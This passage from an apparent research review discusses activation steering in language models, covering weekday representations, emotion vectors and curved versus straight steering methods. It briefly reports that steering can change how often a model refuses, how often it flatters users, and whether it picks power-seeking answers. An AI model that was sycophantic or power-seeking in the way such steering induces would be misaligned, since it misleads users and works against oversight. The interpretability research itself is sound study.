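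Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked at 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The activations were widely scattered. They were typically 0.65 ring radii from their day's centroid, while neighbouring centroids were 0.90 radii apart. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The typical distance fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven clusters with few points between them. Most of the scatter had come from context, which shifts the activations for all seven days together.

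Every excerpt in this search ends with the name of one day, so it is unsurprising that the activation there is close to that day. Text about the small hours between Monday and Tuesday could in principle have filled a gap at some other token, and this search would have missed it. The clock-time experiment partly addresses this, but it also uses the activation at the name of a day.

### Why layer 28 looks smoother

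The two groups steered at different depths, one at layer 28 and the other at layer 2. Only a few layers follow layer 28, so changing the activation there changes the scores for possible answers fairly directly. A change at layer 2 passes through most of the network, which can amplify some differences and suppress others.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose Monday's score exceeds Tuesday's by 4 at Monday's centroid and falls short by 4 at Tuesday's, and that the lead falls steadily along the route. With only these two answers, the probability of Monday is

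p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − 8t))

Monday's probability is 88% a quarter of the way along (t = 0.25), 50% halfway and 12% after three-quarters. The change looks smooth, but nothing in the calculation gives the halfway point a meaning. If later layers multiply the lead by ten, the probability is 98% at t = 0.45 and 2% at t = 0.55, which is almost a step. The same route can therefore produce a gradual or sudden change, depending on how much processing follows.

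A smooth change at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence for intermediate states. A step at layer 2 isn't conclusive either, because later layers could round off a continuous quantity when the task calls for the name of a day. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by using sentences that don't ask for a day. The seven days together had a probability of only about 2% at the point where they measured the output. When they removed the names of days from the output, the pattern became weaker but still had seven peaks.

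The steering position also differed between the two studies. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at the end of the question, where the model is about to answer, while Gupta and colleagues steered at the day named in the sentence. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on the original questions, they again found steps at the day's name in layer 2 and a smooth change at the answer position in layer 28. The two positions are hard to compare within one layer because steering at the day's name worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22, while steering at the answer position had no effect until layer 18. The smoothness could therefore come from the late layer, the answer position, or both.

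Both groups find the days in calendar order around a loop, and both can change the model's behaviour by moving from one day's activation to another's. The objection concerns only the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had already called the weekday and month representations "mostly discontinuous". Days of the week are also discrete, so they may be an unusually poor test of continuity. The numbers task, where the averages from 300 to 700 are all possible inputs, gives more support to a continuous curve. Emotions could resemble either case. People speak of being mildly annoyed or somewhere between sad and angry, but an emotion word may also act as a category, like the name of a day.

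### Steering with emotions

The best-known experiment on emotions uses straight directions. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and measured how active each emotion vector was when the model read about each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

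To test for a causal effect, they steered with 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, on the words describing half of the activities. They scaled each vector to half the length of a typical activation. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model with no prior preference between two activities would then choose the one steered with "blissful" about 77% of the time, and the one steered with "hostile" about 15% of the time. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the earlier correlation between the vector's activation and the scores.

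This is strong evidence that emotion vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The correlation of 0.85 is probably inflated, since the researchers chose vectors to cover both ends of the range, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words for an activity may also change how the model interprets the activity. The experiment doesn't test the shape of the emotion space, because it applies each vector as a single push in a fixed direction and doesn't try intermediate points or a curved path.

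Steering along straight directions changes other behaviour too. Sun and colleagues found that steering along their valence and arousal axes steadily changes the tone of a model's text, how often it refuses requests, and how often it tells users what they want to hear.

### A detour through neutral

Choi and Weber tried a rough version of a curved route, going from joy to anger through neutral. In their maps, joy and anger lie on separate arms of a V with neutral at the vertex, so a straight line between them would cross the empty space between the arms. They reasoned that going through neutral might keep activations closer to natural ones and the text more coherent.

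They asked LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to write one sentence while they steered it towards joy or anger at three layers. In the direct condition, they added the direction that separates the two emotions. In the neutral-first condition, they first applied the direction from the opposite emotion to neutral, then the direction from neutral to the target. Each condition produced 20 sentences. Three people, who didn't know which condition a sentence came from, rated all 80 from 1 to 10 for valence and coherence.

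| Condition | Valence | Coherence | Recognisable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% |
| Neutral first, towards joy | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% |
| Direct, towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% |
| Neutral first, towards anger | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% |

Steering clearly changed the tone, but steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity, and the detour did not make it more coherent. The detour raised the share of recognisable English words from 46% to 53%, but given the reported standard errors, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Choi and Weber call the outcome "suggestive but inconclusive". "Inconclusive" seems fair, but the ratings show little sign of a benefit.

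The experiment may not have tested a detour. If both directions are added at the same layers, their order makes no difference, and the model receives a single push equal to their sum. Suppose anger is at (−1, 1), neutral at (0, 0) and joy at (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, the direction from anger to neutral is (0.71, −0.71) and the direction from neutral to joy is (0.71, 0.71). They add up to (1.41, 0), which is 41% stronger than the direct push from anger to joy, (1, 0), but in the same direction. The directions in the experiment came from trained classifiers, so their sum probably didn't match the direct push exactly, but it would still be a push in one fixed direction.

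The starting point is also a problem, because there is no obvious reason for the activation to be at joy or anger after the model reads "Write one sentence". If it starts near neutral, steering it towards either emotion doesn't require avoiding the gap between the arms. A proper test would start from an angry passage, move the activation to neutral, and then move it towards joy.

### A curved method with mixed results

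In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight steering more directly. Their method, polynomial kernel PCA, describes each activation by a few components that can include squares and products of its coordinates. It takes a straight step in the space of those components and converts the result back into an activation, which generally makes the step curved in the original space. It also adds back, unchanged, the part of the activation that the components don't capture.

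They steered two small models towards sadness, excitement, humour or rudeness, and had another language model score, out of 100, how strongly the responses showed the trait. The table gives the increase in that score.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
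| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

In four comparisons on two emotions, sadness and excitement, the curved method did better twice, worse once and equally well once, which could easily be chance. It did better on most of the other tests, such as making a model choose power-seeking answers. Raval and colleagues attribute this partly to steps that adapt to each activation's position. For power-seeking, step size had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the distance the activation had to travel. The correlations for sadness and excitement were only 0.09 and 0.06, so the steps hardly adapted for the emotions.

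Even a clear win would not show whether the intermediate states are meaningful, because the researchers steered towards one trait at a time and scored the strength of the result. A method could make text very sad without passing through any meaningful emotion on the way.

No published comparison shows that a curved path works better than a straight one for emotions. Taking a detour through neutral did not improve coherence, and the curved method had mixed results. Wurgaft and colleagues list more abstract concepts as untested.

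### How to test for states between emotions

A better test would use emotions that people already place between two others. On Russell's circle, "excited" is at 49°, "happy" at 8° and "calm" at 316°, so "happy" is close to halfway along the arc from "excited" to "calm". Valence is the cosine of the angle, so it is 0.66 for "excited" and 0.72 for "calm". It would stay between those values along a straight line from "excited" to "calm", but along the circle it would rise to 1 before falling again. Moving along the circle should therefore make the model's text clearly happier before it becomes calm.

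Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) provide a useful model for such an experiment in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, although they worked with image generators. They prompted for five ordered levels of a feature, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The three middle levels did not lie on the straight line between the two extremes. Compared with that line, a curve fitted to all five levels gave images closer to the ones the model produced when asked for each level. The curve also predicted the later levels better than the line did when those levels were left out of the fit, which is a stricter test.

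For emotions, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect stories for "excited", "calm" and several emotions between them, with the same topics for each. Include some stories that describe mixtures or mild degrees without using an emotion word.
2. Fit a line and a curve without using the stories for "happy", then check which one passes closer to their activations.
3. Look at individual stories as well as centroids. If half the stories about a mixed emotion are near one endpoint and half near the other, their average will fall in the middle even though no story does.
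4. Steer along the line, the curve and a chain of straight segments, at both an early and a late layer. Also measure sensitivity along each route, as was done for weekdays.
5. After each step, have the model continue a neutral story and ask people to rate the text for valence, arousal and coherence. Ask the model for ratings too, as Bigelow and colleagues did, but keep the probabilities of all 11 possible answers and not just their average.

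The fitted curve would describe more than a list of categories if moving along it at the early layer took the text through recognisable intermediate emotions, and if natural stories about those emotions had activations in the same places. If the output instead stayed at "excited" and then switched to "calm", emotions would look more like weekdays, which are separate categories.

The straight line and the arc might also both succeed, because the emotion maps of Claude and Gemma fit a filled disc at least as well as a ring. In a disc, the straight line from "excited" to "calm" would pass through milder pleasant feelings and the arc through stronger ones, and all of them would be real emotions. The choice of route would then determine which emotions the model passes through, and neither route would be more natural than the other.
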